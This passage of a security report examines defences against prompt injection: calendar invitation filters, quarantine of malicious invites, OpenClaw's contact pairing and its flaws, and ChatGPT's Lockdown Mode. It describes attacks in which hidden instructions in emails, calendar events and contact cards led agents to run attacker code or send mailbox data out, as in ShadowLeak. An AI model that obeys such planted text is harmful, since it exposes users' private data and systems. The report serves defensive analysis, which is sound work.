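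The hidden text in real emails isn't good evidence of success either, because adding it takes a fraudster very little effort. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that closely resembled Sublime's case, with false invoices, an impersonated chief executive and a demand for nearly $50,000. The emails targeted the staff who pay the bills. Someone already sending a million such messages can easily include a few lines in case an AI assistant reads them. The main drawback is that the hidden text can help security software detect the email, as it did when Sublime's software checked the $88,000 invoices.

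Losses may also have happened without anyone recognising the cause. If a financial controller pays a false invoice after an assistant has called it urgent, the company will probably report an ordinary invoice fraud. The email was also written to deceive a person, which is enough to explain the payment, so investigators have little reason to look for invisible text. Even if they found it, they would need a record of what the assistant showed the controller to tell whether the text contributed to the payment.

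## Calendar settings and mail quarantine as filters on unknown senders

A calendar invitation from a stranger usually arrives as an email, which a spam filter can catch. But the invitation can also create an event, which may appear on the calendar even when the filter catches the email. Google lets users decide whose invitations may create events. Microsoft and several security companies have started deleting the event along with the email. The companies developed these measures to protect people from spam and phishing, but they also affect what an assistant can read.

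### Who counts as a known sender

PhoneArena's *Google Calendar update brings simplified controls over unwanted events* reports that Google had previously reduced Calendar's invitation settings to two. "From everyone" let anyone's invitations onto the calendar. The other setting created a good deal of extra work because it kept each invitation off the calendar until the user had responded to it by email, even if it came from their own manager.

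On 20 July 2022, Google added a middle option, "Only if the sender is known". Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known senders as people in the user's organisation or contacts and people the user has interacted with before. Anyone else's invitation still arrives by email, and the event appears on the calendar only after the user accepts it.

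Google doesn't define "interacted" precisely, and Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* explains it in two different ways. The first includes anyone the user has sent email to or received it from, and the second includes people whose invitations the user has accepted. A sales representative who wrote once and got no answer would be known only under the first. The second is much safer because it depends on something the user chose to do, and Google should say which is right.

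The filter can also mark people the user knows as unknown. Google advises users who keep seeing this to check that their account lets Google save contact information when they interact with people. Like Microsoft's block on external email, the filter doesn't help against a colleague's hijacked account.

### Google's defaults and two universities that changed them

Many people never open their calendar settings, so the number of calendars strangers can write to depends largely on the default. For business accounts, the default is still "From everyone", according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of Google's August 2026 announcement. An organisation's administrator can change this default.

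The default for personal accounts is less clear. Chrome Unboxed reported that Google kept "From everyone" as the default when it launched the known-senders option in 2022. Google later turned on the stricter option for some people. Chrome Unboxed's *Google Calendar is now automatically enabling spam protection on your behalf* describes the message notifying them, and Zeeg's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, a help page from a scheduling service, says the option is on by default "for some users". Google's help page explains the three choices without naming a default. Two people with ordinary Gmail addresses may therefore have different settings without knowing it, and would have to check their event settings to find out.

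Some organisations have replaced Google's default with their own. Mount Holyoke, a college in Massachusetts, made "Only if the sender is known" its default on 1 December 2025 to block spam while still adding invitations from people its users know. It warned that some spam invitations come from criminals testing new kinds of phishing.

Brown University made the same change and gave more detailed reasons. Its *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* cites a worldwide increase in calendar phishing and says that unwanted events were bypassing the university's security services, often arriving without an accompanying email. Oliveira (2025), in *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, told Brown's users that the old default had "worked well for years" until scammers and unsolicited vendors began to exploit it.

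According to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, a new default applies only to new calendars and to existing ones whose owners haven't chosen a setting themselves, and it affects only invitations received after the change. If a criminal had sent a Mount Holyoke student an invitation in November 2025 for a date the following spring, the event would have stayed on the calendar after the default changed.

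Both universities let people switch back to "From everyone". Until August 2026, administrators could not prevent this because Google let them set only the default. On 14 August, Google began giving them a setting that controls which of the three options their users may choose. A company that connects an assistant to its employees' calendars has a good reason to remove "From everyone" from the list, at least for staff who rarely meet outsiders.

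### One invitation under each setting

Suppose Dina runs a gallery and has connected an assistant to her Gmail and Google Calendar. On Monday, a shipping company she has never dealt with invites her to a call on Thursday afternoon. In the invitation's description, the company lists its services and asks for the gallery's opening hours. The table shows where the description ends up before Dina responds, and what would happen to a colleague's invitation.

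| Dina's setting | The shipper's invitation | The same invitation if Gmail treats the email as spam | A colleague's invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From everyone | Calendar, and usually inbox | Calendar and spam folder | Calendar, and usually inbox |
| Only if the sender is known | Inbox only | Spam folder only | Calendar, and usually inbox |
| When I respond to the invitation in email | Inbox only | Spam folder only | Inbox only |

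On Thursday morning, Dina asks her assistant what she has on today. If her calendar is set to "From everyone", the search returns the shipper's event, and its description enters the assistant's context. The attacks on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation depended on event text reaching the context in this way. Under either of the stricter settings, the event isn't on her calendar, so an assistant that looks only there should not find it.

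But if Dina asks what has come in by email this week, the assistant may well read the invitation in her inbox, including the question about opening hours. The same could happen with a morning briefing that draws on both mail and calendar. The stricter settings therefore keep the stranger's text out of her calendar but leave it in her inbox. Microsoft's block on external email goes further, because it keeps outside messages out of Copilot's context while leaving them in the inbox. The pairing codes used by OpenClaw also restrict what the assistant processes, since it ignores an unknown contact's messages until the owner approves the contact.

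Moving the text from the calendar to the inbox still helps. To be found, an event only needs the right date, but an email has to match what Dina asks about or be recent enough to appear in a summary of new mail. The email also has to pass the spam filter, and under the stricter settings, an invitation that fails the filter leaves nothing on the calendar.

If Dina accepts, the text still moves to her calendar. According to Mount Holyoke's page, the invitation email lets her either have Google add this and all future invitations from the sender, or answer "Yes" to this one and leave the sender unknown. The second option is better for someone with an assistant, because she has read only this invitation and can't know what the shipper will send later.

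A Google Calendar setting lets people who can see or edit a user's events also see pending invitations that aren't yet visible on the user's own calendar. This is useful if Dina's deputy handles her appointments. However, the deputy may also have an AI assistant, and Google's help page doesn't specify whether an assistant connected to the deputy's account can read these invitations. Dina can turn the setting off, but her deputy would then have to find new invitations in her email.

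### What the stricter settings cost

The most obvious drawback is that people can miss meetings. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, written for users of its scheduling service, says that people who haven't dealt with the sender before will see a grey banner reading "Unknown sender: not added to calendar yet". They then have to click "I know the sender" and respond "Yes". Someone who books a call with a new client and assumes the event will appear by itself may not turn up.

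The assistant can make this worse. If Dina does want to speak to the shipper but hasn't responded yet, her calendar shows Thursday afternoon as free. An assistant asked to schedule a dentist's appointment could book it for the same hour, and the calendar wouldn't show the clash.

Calendly's article explains how to switch back to "From everyone", which lets in invitations from a new client but also from every other stranger. Google's advice to add trusted people to the contacts list is safer, though it works only for people whose invitations the user expects.

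Brown expected the change to be hardest on staff who manage other people's calendars and on people who often schedule meetings with outsiders. It suggests they create a Gmail filter that collects outside invitations under a prominent label. The label makes invitations harder to overlook, but someone still has to read them all.

Google also warns that the known-senders option might reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which a former colleague or a job applicant might mind. It gives no such warning for the other options. Someone who wants to avoid the signal could require a response to every invitation, but they would then have to answer their colleagues' invitations by hand as well.

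In August 2026, Google also began letting Workspace customers block individual people in Calendar. This removes the blocked person's events and invitations, according to Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker* (2026), whereas changing a default leaves existing ones in place. But as in Drive, users block someone only after receiving a first unwanted item, which an assistant may already have read.

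Google has extended this filtering to Google Chat, with a setting that restricts conversation requests to known senders, according to University of Michigan's *U-M Google January February 2026 Summary*. As with business calendars, anyone can send a request by default.

### The rise in malicious invitations

Criminals sent far more malicious invitations in 2026 than the universities had faced when they changed their settings. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports counts from Check Point, which sells email security. Check Point found a few thousand emails with malicious invitations in April, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October, when the daily rate was about 13 times September's.

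Sublime also recorded a sharp rise, according to Zorz's article. Such invitations increased by 1,216% from July to August, and the total for the first half of September exceeded the whole of August by 1,426%. Together, these increases mean that Sublime saw about 200 times as many in that half-month as in all of July. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Keep seeing strange meetings and events in your calendar?*, put the growth since May at 33,000%. Percentages this large partly reflect how rare such invitations were in the spring, so Check Point's counts are a better guide to the scale.

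Fake Microsoft 365 invitations went to more than 40,000 organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Calendar Phishing Targets 40,000 Organizations* (2026).

The campaigns Zorz describes tried to get people to type their passwords into a fake Microsoft sign-in page or install software that would give the sender control of their computer. Zorz mentions no instructions for an AI assistant, so the rise is not evidence that criminals have adopted the methods researchers tested on Gemini. It does show that strangers can place text on calendars in very large numbers and at almost no cost, because the senders use free, legitimate services.

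An assistant could help such a campaign even though the senders didn't write the invitation with assistants in mind. An odd event about an expiring account looks more genuine when an assistant lists it between the team meeting and lunch, just as the false request looked more genuine on Carla's morning list.

### When quarantine removes only the email

Quarantine is supposed to keep a dangerous message away from everyone until someone has checked it. It can fail with an invitation because both the email and the calendar entry have to be removed. Mark Morris, who works on threat detection at Sublime, wrote on the company's blog that email and calendars use different protocols, so there is a "non-zero chance" that the meeting will reach the calendar even if security software quarantines the email.

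Sublime Security's *5 email security trends from 2025* makes the stronger claim that the event "is still automatically added" when a security product catches the email, because of the default settings at the major email providers. Morris's wording is more accurate, since the outcome depends on those settings and on the security product. Under Google's stricter settings, for example, an unknown sender's event shouldn't appear unless the user responds to the email.

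Microsoft says that Outlook automatically creates a calendar entry when an invitation email arrives, and that the entry can stay, with its text and links intact, after a security team finds the email is malicious and removes it from the inbox. Check Point reports that an event can sometimes remain even when its software blocks the email before it reaches the inbox.

For an assistant, the leftover event may matter more than the email. A security team that sees the email in quarantine could reasonably consider the case closed, but the event remains among the employee's real meetings, and the assistant will retrieve it when asked anything about that day. Even if a classifier correctly detects instructions for an assistant in the email, the assistant can still read them in the event.

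Defender's quarantine for emails that contain prompt injection may not cover calendar entries, since Microsoft's notice about it doesn't mention them. The data protection rule that keeps emails with a chosen sensitivity label away from Copilot doesn't support calendar invitations, according to Microsoft's documentation.

### Deleting the event along with the email

Microsoft began to close the gap in September 2025, about a year before the surge. Security teams that use Defender for Office 365 can remove an email in several ways, including moving it to the junk folder, a soft delete and a hard delete. Microsoft announced in *Hard delete action now removes calendar entries from malicious meeting invite emails* (2025) that a hard delete would also remove the calendar event the email created. It planned to finish the release worldwide that month and for US government customers in October. The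 change is on by default.

The notice says that this "ensures that threats are fully eradicated", which is too strong. In *Strengthening calendar security through enhanced remediation*, published in November, Microsoft employee nithinnara (2025) more modestly called the change a "first step". The change works wherever a security team starts a hard delete, whether from Defender's search tools or through another program. But Microsoft describes no such effect for milder actions, and moving a suspicious invitation to the junk folder may leave the event in place. In a 2026 campaign that used fake domain-renewal notices, the security company Fortra found that the events stayed on victims' calendars, with working reminders, unless someone used a hard delete.

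A hard delete does not remove an event that an employee added by hand after opening the calendar file attached to an email. The sender can also restore a deleted event by sending the invitation again, so a security team should block the sender as well.

Other companies remove events automatically. According to MSSP Alert, Sublime's software deletes the event whenever the software or a user sends the email to quarantine, spam or the trash. MSSP Alert also quotes Sublime as saying that few email security products remove events at all. Check Point's software removes the event whenever it blocks the email, according to the company's *Enhanced Protection for Calendar-Based Attacks in Microsoft 365 Emails*. Customers who installed Check Point's software before March 2026 have to grant it a new permission for this, and those who haven't may wrongly assume they are protected.

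Security software sometimes quarantines genuine messages. If it mistakes a customer's invitation for phishing, automatic removal also takes the meeting off the calendar, and the employee may miss it. A hard delete by a security team is less likely to cause this because someone has usually reviewed the email first, but that review takes time.

The delay is a bigger problem with an assistant than without one. A person might not look at next Thursday's events until Wednesday, which gives the security team several days to act. An assistant that prepares a briefing every morning or looks for free hours may read the event within hours of its arrival. Deleting the event afterwards doesn't recall an email the assistant has already sent or remove text it has saved to its long-term memory. If the calendar accepts only known senders, the assistant won't find a stranger's event there in those hours,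 though it may still find the invitation email.

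## Approval of unknown contacts in OpenClaw

By default, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, holds back a stranger's direct message before any of it reaches the model. This is stricter than Google's known-senders setting, which keeps a stranger's invitation off the calendar but leaves its text in the inbox, where an assistant may still read it.

People run OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented server and talk to it through services they already use, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can read files, run commands and browse the web, depending on what the owner has enabled. Willison (2026) traces it to a program from November 2025 that sent and answered WhatsApp messages. It went through several names before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

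A stranger's email usually affects an assistant only if a search retrieves it. But a chat agent treats an incoming message as a request, so anyone who can message it can give it tasks unless something checks who is writing. Early versions of OpenClaw often had no such check. The release notes for *clawdbot 2026.1.8*, from January 2026, warn that a bot whose owner hadn't set up an allowlist "could be open to anyone". That release made the owner's approval of unknown contacts the default on six messaging services.

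### How pairing works

OpenClaw calls this approval pairing. OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a page of the official documentation, describes the procedure.

1. Someone who isn't on the approved list sends the agent a direct message. The software that connects OpenClaw to the messaging service checks the sender before passing anything on.
2. OpenClaw replies with an eight-character code and doesn't process the message.
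3. The request joins a queue on OpenClaw's control page, which shows the owner the sender's ID and some details about them.
4. The owner approves the sender, either on that page or by entering the code in a command line. The owner can also dismiss the request, but this doesn't block the sender, who can ask again later.
5. If the owner does nothing, the code expires after an hour.

Each account on a channel can have up to three pending requests, and OpenClaw ignores further requests until one expires or the owner deals with it. This stops strangers from flooding the queue, though a genuine new contact may have to wait.

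The code can also help the owner check who is asking. If a friend reads it out over the phone, the owner knows the request came from the friend's account and not from someone using the friend's name.

Pairing is awkward on an owner's personal number. Suppose Emil has connected OpenClaw to his own WhatsApp account, and a plumber writes to confirm an appointment. Emil can still read the message in WhatsApp, but the plumber gets a pairing code he doesn't understand.

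### What an approved contact can do

Other messaging services also limit contact from strangers. Instagram puts messages from people the user doesn't follow in a requests folder, and Microsoft Teams asks the user to accept or block a new contact from another organisation. LinkedIn lets people add a note to an invitation to connect, while WhatsApp shows a message from an unknown number with options to block or report the sender.

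These features are designed to let a person look at a request before deciding, so the service keeps the stranger's text and shows at least part of it. If an assistant can read the requests folder, that text can enter its context while the request is pending, and the user's refusal may come too late. A service with its own assistant should prevent it from reading pending requests and tell users that it does so.

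Approving a contact also allows more in OpenClaw than on a social network. Accepting a LinkedIn invitation lets the other person write to the user, but approving an OpenClaw contact lets that person give tasks to an agent that may have access to the user's files.

Suppose Emil approves his sister so she can ask the agent about a family holiday. By default, her messages join the same conversation as his, which may include a discussion of his debts. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* recommends giving each sender a separate conversation when several people can write to the agent. That would keep Emil's debts out of his sister's conversation, but wouldn't by itself limit which tools and files her requests can reach.

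If the agent has no owner yet, approving someone from the command line automatically makes that person the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. The control page does this only if the approver ticks a box. Emil should therefore set up his own account first, especially if he uses the command line.

### The other contact policies

Pairing is one of four policies for direct messages.

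| Policy | What happens to a stranger's message | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing (default) | The sender gets a code, and the model doesn't see the message | Owners who sometimes add new people |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks the message and sends no code | Owners whose contacts rarely change |
| Open | The model processes the message as a request | Public bots with few or no tools |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores all direct messages on that channel | Agents used only in groups or on other channels |

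Emil would probably be better off with an allowlist, because the plumber wouldn't get a puzzling reply. He would have to add new people himself, but someone who uses an agent on a personal number may have only two or three people to add.

An owner is unlikely to choose the open policy by accident, because it also requires adding a wildcard, which matches every sender, to the allowlist. A few workplace channels have other defaults, according to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*. On ClickClack, for example, OpenClaw accepts messages from every member of the workspace by default.

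### Group chats

Someone approved for direct messages doesn't automatically gain access in group chats. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the software first checks whether the owner has permitted the group and the sender. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent, because by default the agent responds only when someone addresses it.

These checks determine who can start a task, but they don't fully control what the model reads. OpenClaw keeps messages that don't mention the agent and uses them as background for later requests. By default, it also gives the model quoted messages and earlier parts of the discussion, even from people who aren't on the allowlist.

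For example, Emil has permitted his running club's group but allowed only himself and the club secretary to give the agent tasks. A new member posts a long message about Sunday's route, and the secretary then asks the agent to summarise the plans. The new member couldn't have made that request, but it can bring their message into the agent's context.

Owners can close this gap with a setting that removes quoted and earlier text from people who aren't on the allowlist. The summary would then leave out the new member's route, which may be what the secretary wanted to know. If someone reports that the model can see such text, OpenClaw treats the report as a suggestion for improvement unless it shows that someone got past a security boundary. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but owners who have read that strangers never reach the model could easily assume the same is true in groups.

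### Why refusing differs from judging

Like Microsoft's block on external email, pairing checks only the sender, so rewording a message won't help an attacker get past it. A model that judges messages has to read them, so the attacker's text can affect its decision.

Models have become much better at resisting such attacks. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public test from 2026 with 272,000 attempted attacks on AI agents. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user, so the rates exclude harmful actions that the user could see.

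Even a 0.5% success rate is high if a stranger can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who sent 200 messages would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers who learn from their failures may do better. OpenClaw's documentation mentions published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt. With pairing, sending more messages doesn't get a stranger any further if the software works as intended.

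However, pairing blocks strangers with a legitimate reason to write, such as a plumber, as well as criminals, and it lets through anything an approved contact sends. OpenClaw's documentation therefore also recommends using a strong model and firmly limiting its tools for tasks where the owner could not accept a failure.

### Strangers' words from trusted senders

Like Microsoft's and Google's sender rules, pairing doesn't help if someone takes over a trusted contact's account. The owner would have to notice that something was wrong and remove the contact from the list.

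Trusted people also pass on things that strangers wrote. The security company Imperva tested this in *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*. A stranger sent the user a contact card or a shared location containing hidden instructions, and the user passed it to OpenClaw. The agent then downloaded and ran a program from a server that Imperva controlled. Pairing couldn't have prevented this, because the message came from the owner.

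OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names and location labels out of the user's message into a separate field for untrusted information. The fix still depends on the model treating that field as untrusted. Imperva saw similar weaknesses in other personal assistants.

### Email, web pages and attachments

Pairing doesn't control what the agent reads while it works. OpenClaw's documentation describes the content itself as "a threat surface" and warns that emails, web pages and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent.

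For these routes, the documentation recommends several precautions:

- **A separate reader.** An agent without tools reads the outside text and passes a summary to the main agent.
- **A sandbox.** This keeps tools away from the owner's files and passwords, but owners have to switch it on themselves.
- **Markers.** OpenClaw marks text from outside sources as untrusted.

The separate reader is close to the remedy David C relays, because the model that handles a stranger's text has few powers. It can't send an email or delete a file, even if the text contains instructions to do so. But the main agent, which has the tools, still reads that model's summary, so a false statement in an email can reach that agent.

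Owners also have to restrict how the two agents communicate, because OpenClaw lets any agent message any other by default. The Gmail connection needs similar care because, although OpenClaw handles each incoming email in a separate conversation, the agent keeps all its tools unless the owner removes them.

An owner could therefore leave pairing on, connect their Gmail account and still be exposed to every stranger who knows their email address, like a Copilot user whose company hasn't blocked external mail. Pairing is already on, but to reduce this risk the owner has to find the advice in the documentation and configure several settings correctly.

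### CVE-2026-22170

In March 2026, OpenClaw's developers disclosed a fault that affected BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. If the owner's allowlist was empty, the software treated unknown senders as approved under both the pairing and allowlist policies.

The list would normally be empty on a new installation, before the owner has added anyone. The fault could therefore affect people who had kept the recommended default, and they would have seen no sign of a problem on the settings page.

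The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22, so an empty list now admits nobody. They also made messages and reactions go through the same check, so that later versions wouldn't start checking them differently. The advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026) reproduces, rates the flaw as medium (5.3 out of 10). The developers reasoned that few people use the plugin's address publicly and that an attacker would need to be able to reach it. This is fair for a private address, but the risk was higher for anyone who had given the address out widely and let the agent use powerful tools.

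Other faults have affected the same checks. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes how BlueBubbles could accept a person in a group because the owner had approved them for direct messages. GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) describes how approval on one account could carry over to another.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. About a quarter, 119, concerned connections to messaging services. Of the 35 of these that the researchers examined closely, 13 occurred because the allowlist relied on names people can change instead of permanent account numbers. The developers had considered matching by username on Telegram a feature, so one of the project's tests confirmed that it worked. Telegram allowlists now accept only numeric IDs, and a repair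 tool converts old entries.

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the 13 flaws on developers writing a separate check for each messaging service, and argue that a single shared check would have prevented them all. That seems right for those cases, but the BlueBubbles fault was in code that was already shared. Developers can fix a mistake in a shared check once, but until they do, it can affect every channel that uses the check. A shared check would need tests for unusual settings, including an empty list.

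### How many owners change the default

There appears to be no public count of how many owners have switched from pairing to the open policy. Several studies measure something similar, and readers could mistake their figures for that count.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet on 31 January. That figure counts exposed gateways, the programs that control the agent, and an owner can expose the gateway while still requiring approval for WhatsApp messages. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and found that none turned on the sandbox, although 62% required authentication at the gateway. People who publish their settings may differ from those who don't.

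*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyses 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Access-control failures were among the most commonly reported weaknesses. The researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness, and these reports can't show how many owners use a given policy.

Most owners probably keep the default. Opening the agent to everyone takes deliberate effort, and *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that users decide what their agent can reach when they install it, not while it is working. However, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that owners who do change the settings can weaken a protection without meaning to, because OpenClaw's allowlists apply at several levels with complicated rules about which takes priority.

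OpenClaw's security audit already checks for agents that have tools and accept direct messages from anyone. If owners agreed to share their results anonymously, the project could publish the missing figure for how common such agents are.

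## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and risk labels

OpenClaw's pairing and Microsoft's block on external email keep text from strangers away from the model. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, mostly lets that text in but restricts how data can leave. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated the kind of data theft that such a setting could prevent.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature, launched in February 2025, that works through many sources by itself and writes a report. It can search the web and any accounts the user connects, such as Gmail. Radware found that an outsider could steal data from a connected mailbox by sending its owner a single email, and named the flaw ShadowLeak.

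The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes an attack that worked without the mailbox's owner opening the attacker's email. When the owner asked Deep Research to summarise the day's messages, the agent read the email, followed instructions hidden in it, and sent private details from the mailbox to a web address that the attacker controlled.

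Like EchoLeak, this zero-click attack depended on the owner asking the assistant for something. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* adds that the request had to include sources from the web. Such a request is ordinary, since combining private messages with public sources is one of the main reasons to connect a mailbox to Deep Research.

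OpenAI's own servers sent the data out, so an employer would have been unlikely to notice, as with Copilot's generated files in ReLeak. Radware's researchers chose Gmail because many people connect it, and argued that an attacker could also use Google Drive, Dropbox or SharePoint.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and it marked the report as resolved on 3 September. It confirmed to The Record that it had received the report, but didn't describe the fix in its statement. When Radware published its findings on 18 September, it had seen no real attacks. OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode five months later doesn't mention ShadowLeak, so we can't say that the flaw led to the new mode.

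### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations on Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-managed Business accounts.

The table follows the current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

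| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let code made there access the network |
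| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes to outside services where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in organisations | The administrator decides |

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A developer could easily turn it on and assume that it covers all of OpenAI's products, when Codex still has whatever network access they gave it.

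People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is sensible, because someone who needs today's exchange rate shouldn't have to unlock every chat. But memory stays on unless the user turns it off separately, so the unlocked chat may still have access to private details from earlier ones.

### Why reading a stored page keeps data in

A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an assistant can leak private information just by trying to open a page, as happened in ShadowLeak.

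In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads copies of web pages stored by OpenAI. OpenAI says no live request leaves the network it controls, so the site's owner receives nothing. If an attack caused the model to request a URL containing someone's salary, no stored copy would exist and the attempt would fail. The protection depends on OpenAI never fetching a missing page on demand, since that would be a live request.

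Stored pages are fine for looking up how a pension works but much less useful for checking whether a train is late. They can also contain hidden instructions, because OpenAI copies whatever the site's owner wrote.

OpenAI switched Deep Research off, though it could have limited it to stored pages instead. It says it disables some features entirely when it can't give strong guarantees about the safety of the data, but it doesn't say why it couldn't give them for Deep Research.

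### What "deterministic" means

OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies them the same way every time, without first using a model to judge whether a request looks suspicious. If agent mode is off, for example, it is off for harmless tasks as well as attacks.

An attack can therefore mislead the model completely and still fail, because the model has no working tool for sending the data. Willison (2026) considers it crucial that Lockdown Mode doesn't rely on AI systems that an attacker could subvert, and writes that the mode "looks really good to me".

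However, even if Lockdown Mode's blocks work every time, data can still leak through routes they don't cover. On 5 November 2026, Check Point disclosed that a weakness in another feature of the ChatGPT app could let data leak despite Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September. OpenAI doesn't promise that the mode will prevent every leak, and on its help page it warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and newly discovered techniques.

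Microsoft faced the same problem with Copilot, where ReLeak got data out through three different exits. Microsoft kept the features and repaired each one, whereas Lockdown Mode removes several features, which leaves OpenAI fewer exits to secure. Check Point's finding shows that some exits remain and that the developers may not know how many.

### One malicious email under both settings

Suppose Farah is the finance director of a company that uses ChatGPT Enterprise. Her administrator lets ChatGPT read her Gmail but not send or change anything. A stranger emails her about office space, and the email contains hidden instructions to find a colleague's salary and pass it to a website. Farah asks ChatGPT to summarise the week's messages about the office move.

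| Stage | Normal settings | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | It reaches Farah's inbox | The same |
| ChatGPT searches her mail | The email enters the context | The same, because the administrator allows it |
| The model reads the instructions | It may ignore them or follow them | The same |
| If it follows them, it looks for the salary | It may find the figure in another email | The same |
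| It tries to open the attacker's web address | The salary reaches the attacker unless another safeguard stops the request | The request never leaves OpenAI's network |
| It writes the summary | The summary may be wrong | The summary may be wrong |

Even under normal settings, the theft is far from certain, because the model may recognise the attack and OpenAI has other protections against leaks through web addresses. Lockdown Mode makes a difference when these defences fail.

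On a personal account, ChatGPT might not be able to read Farah's Gmail, because Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live connectors, among other features. The stranger's email would then stay out of the context, but Farah would have no summary. If she saved the messages and uploaded them as files, ChatGPT could summarise them, but the hidden instructions would also enter the context.

### The harms that remain

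OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't stop malicious instructions from appearing in what ChatGPT reads. It gives the example of an uploaded file whose hidden instructions lead to an incorrect answer. The mode would not have helped Carla, who changed a supplier's bank details herself because of a false item on her morning list.

Lockdown Mode prevents some harmful actions as well as leaks. It turns off agent mode and blocks changes to outside services, so ChatGPT should be unable to send anything like the resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas. A company loses part of this protection if its administrator allows ChatGPT to send email for people in Lockdown Mode.

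### What administrators can allow

In an organisation, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If someone also has a role that permits more, the Lockdown Mode restrictions still apply. The role doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so the administrator has to choose which apps, and which actions within each app, people with the role may use.

This flexibility is useful because a finance team may be unable to work without its accounting software. But if the administrator assigns the role and never reviews the apps, an executive could have weaker protection than someone with a free account. OpenAI should make the stricter treatment of personal accounts the default for organisations too, and let administrators add exceptions.

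OpenAI's help page divides the actions an administrator might enable into two levels of risk. Nothing on its list is rated low.

- **High risk.** This covers any use of an app the company doesn't trust, even just to read from it. It also covers changes made through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- **Medium risk.** This covers reading from trusted apps, searching an index that an administrator manages, and making changes that only trusted people can see.

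Reading from an untrusted app is dangerous because the app's operator receives the request, which may contain private information. Reading from a trusted app is safer in that respect, but it can still supply secrets an attacker wants to send out by another route. A managed index works a little like the stored web pages, since ChatGPT can search it without contacting the outside service each time.

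Asking who can see a change would have identified the danger in Miggo's attack on Gemini, where the assistant copied private meetings into a new calendar event that an outsider could read. But an administrator enables an action for the whole app, while visibility can differ between events or documents. Someone may keep most of their calendar private and still share a few events with a supplier. OpenAI advises leaving the action off unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, which for many shared calendars will mean leaving it off.

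### Whose work suits a restriction on exits

Willison argues that, of the three conditions in his lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. This is true for someone like Farah, who wants help with her correspondence. An assistant would be of little use to her if it couldn't see her private data, and it would miss the landlord's offer if it couldn't read outside email, but she can do without live web pages while she reads the offer.

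This is less true for a market analyst who uses ChatGPT mainly to follow the day's news and connects a mailbox only to find colleagues' notes. The analyst would lose a great deal in Lockdown Mode but very little under a rule like Microsoft's that kept outside email away from the assistant. Malicious web pages could still reach the assistant under that rule, but strangers could not reach it just by knowing an email address.

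OpenAI says it designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the group more broadly as people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. A bookkeeper at a small building firm might fit that description, but she is unlikely to think she needs an advanced security setting.

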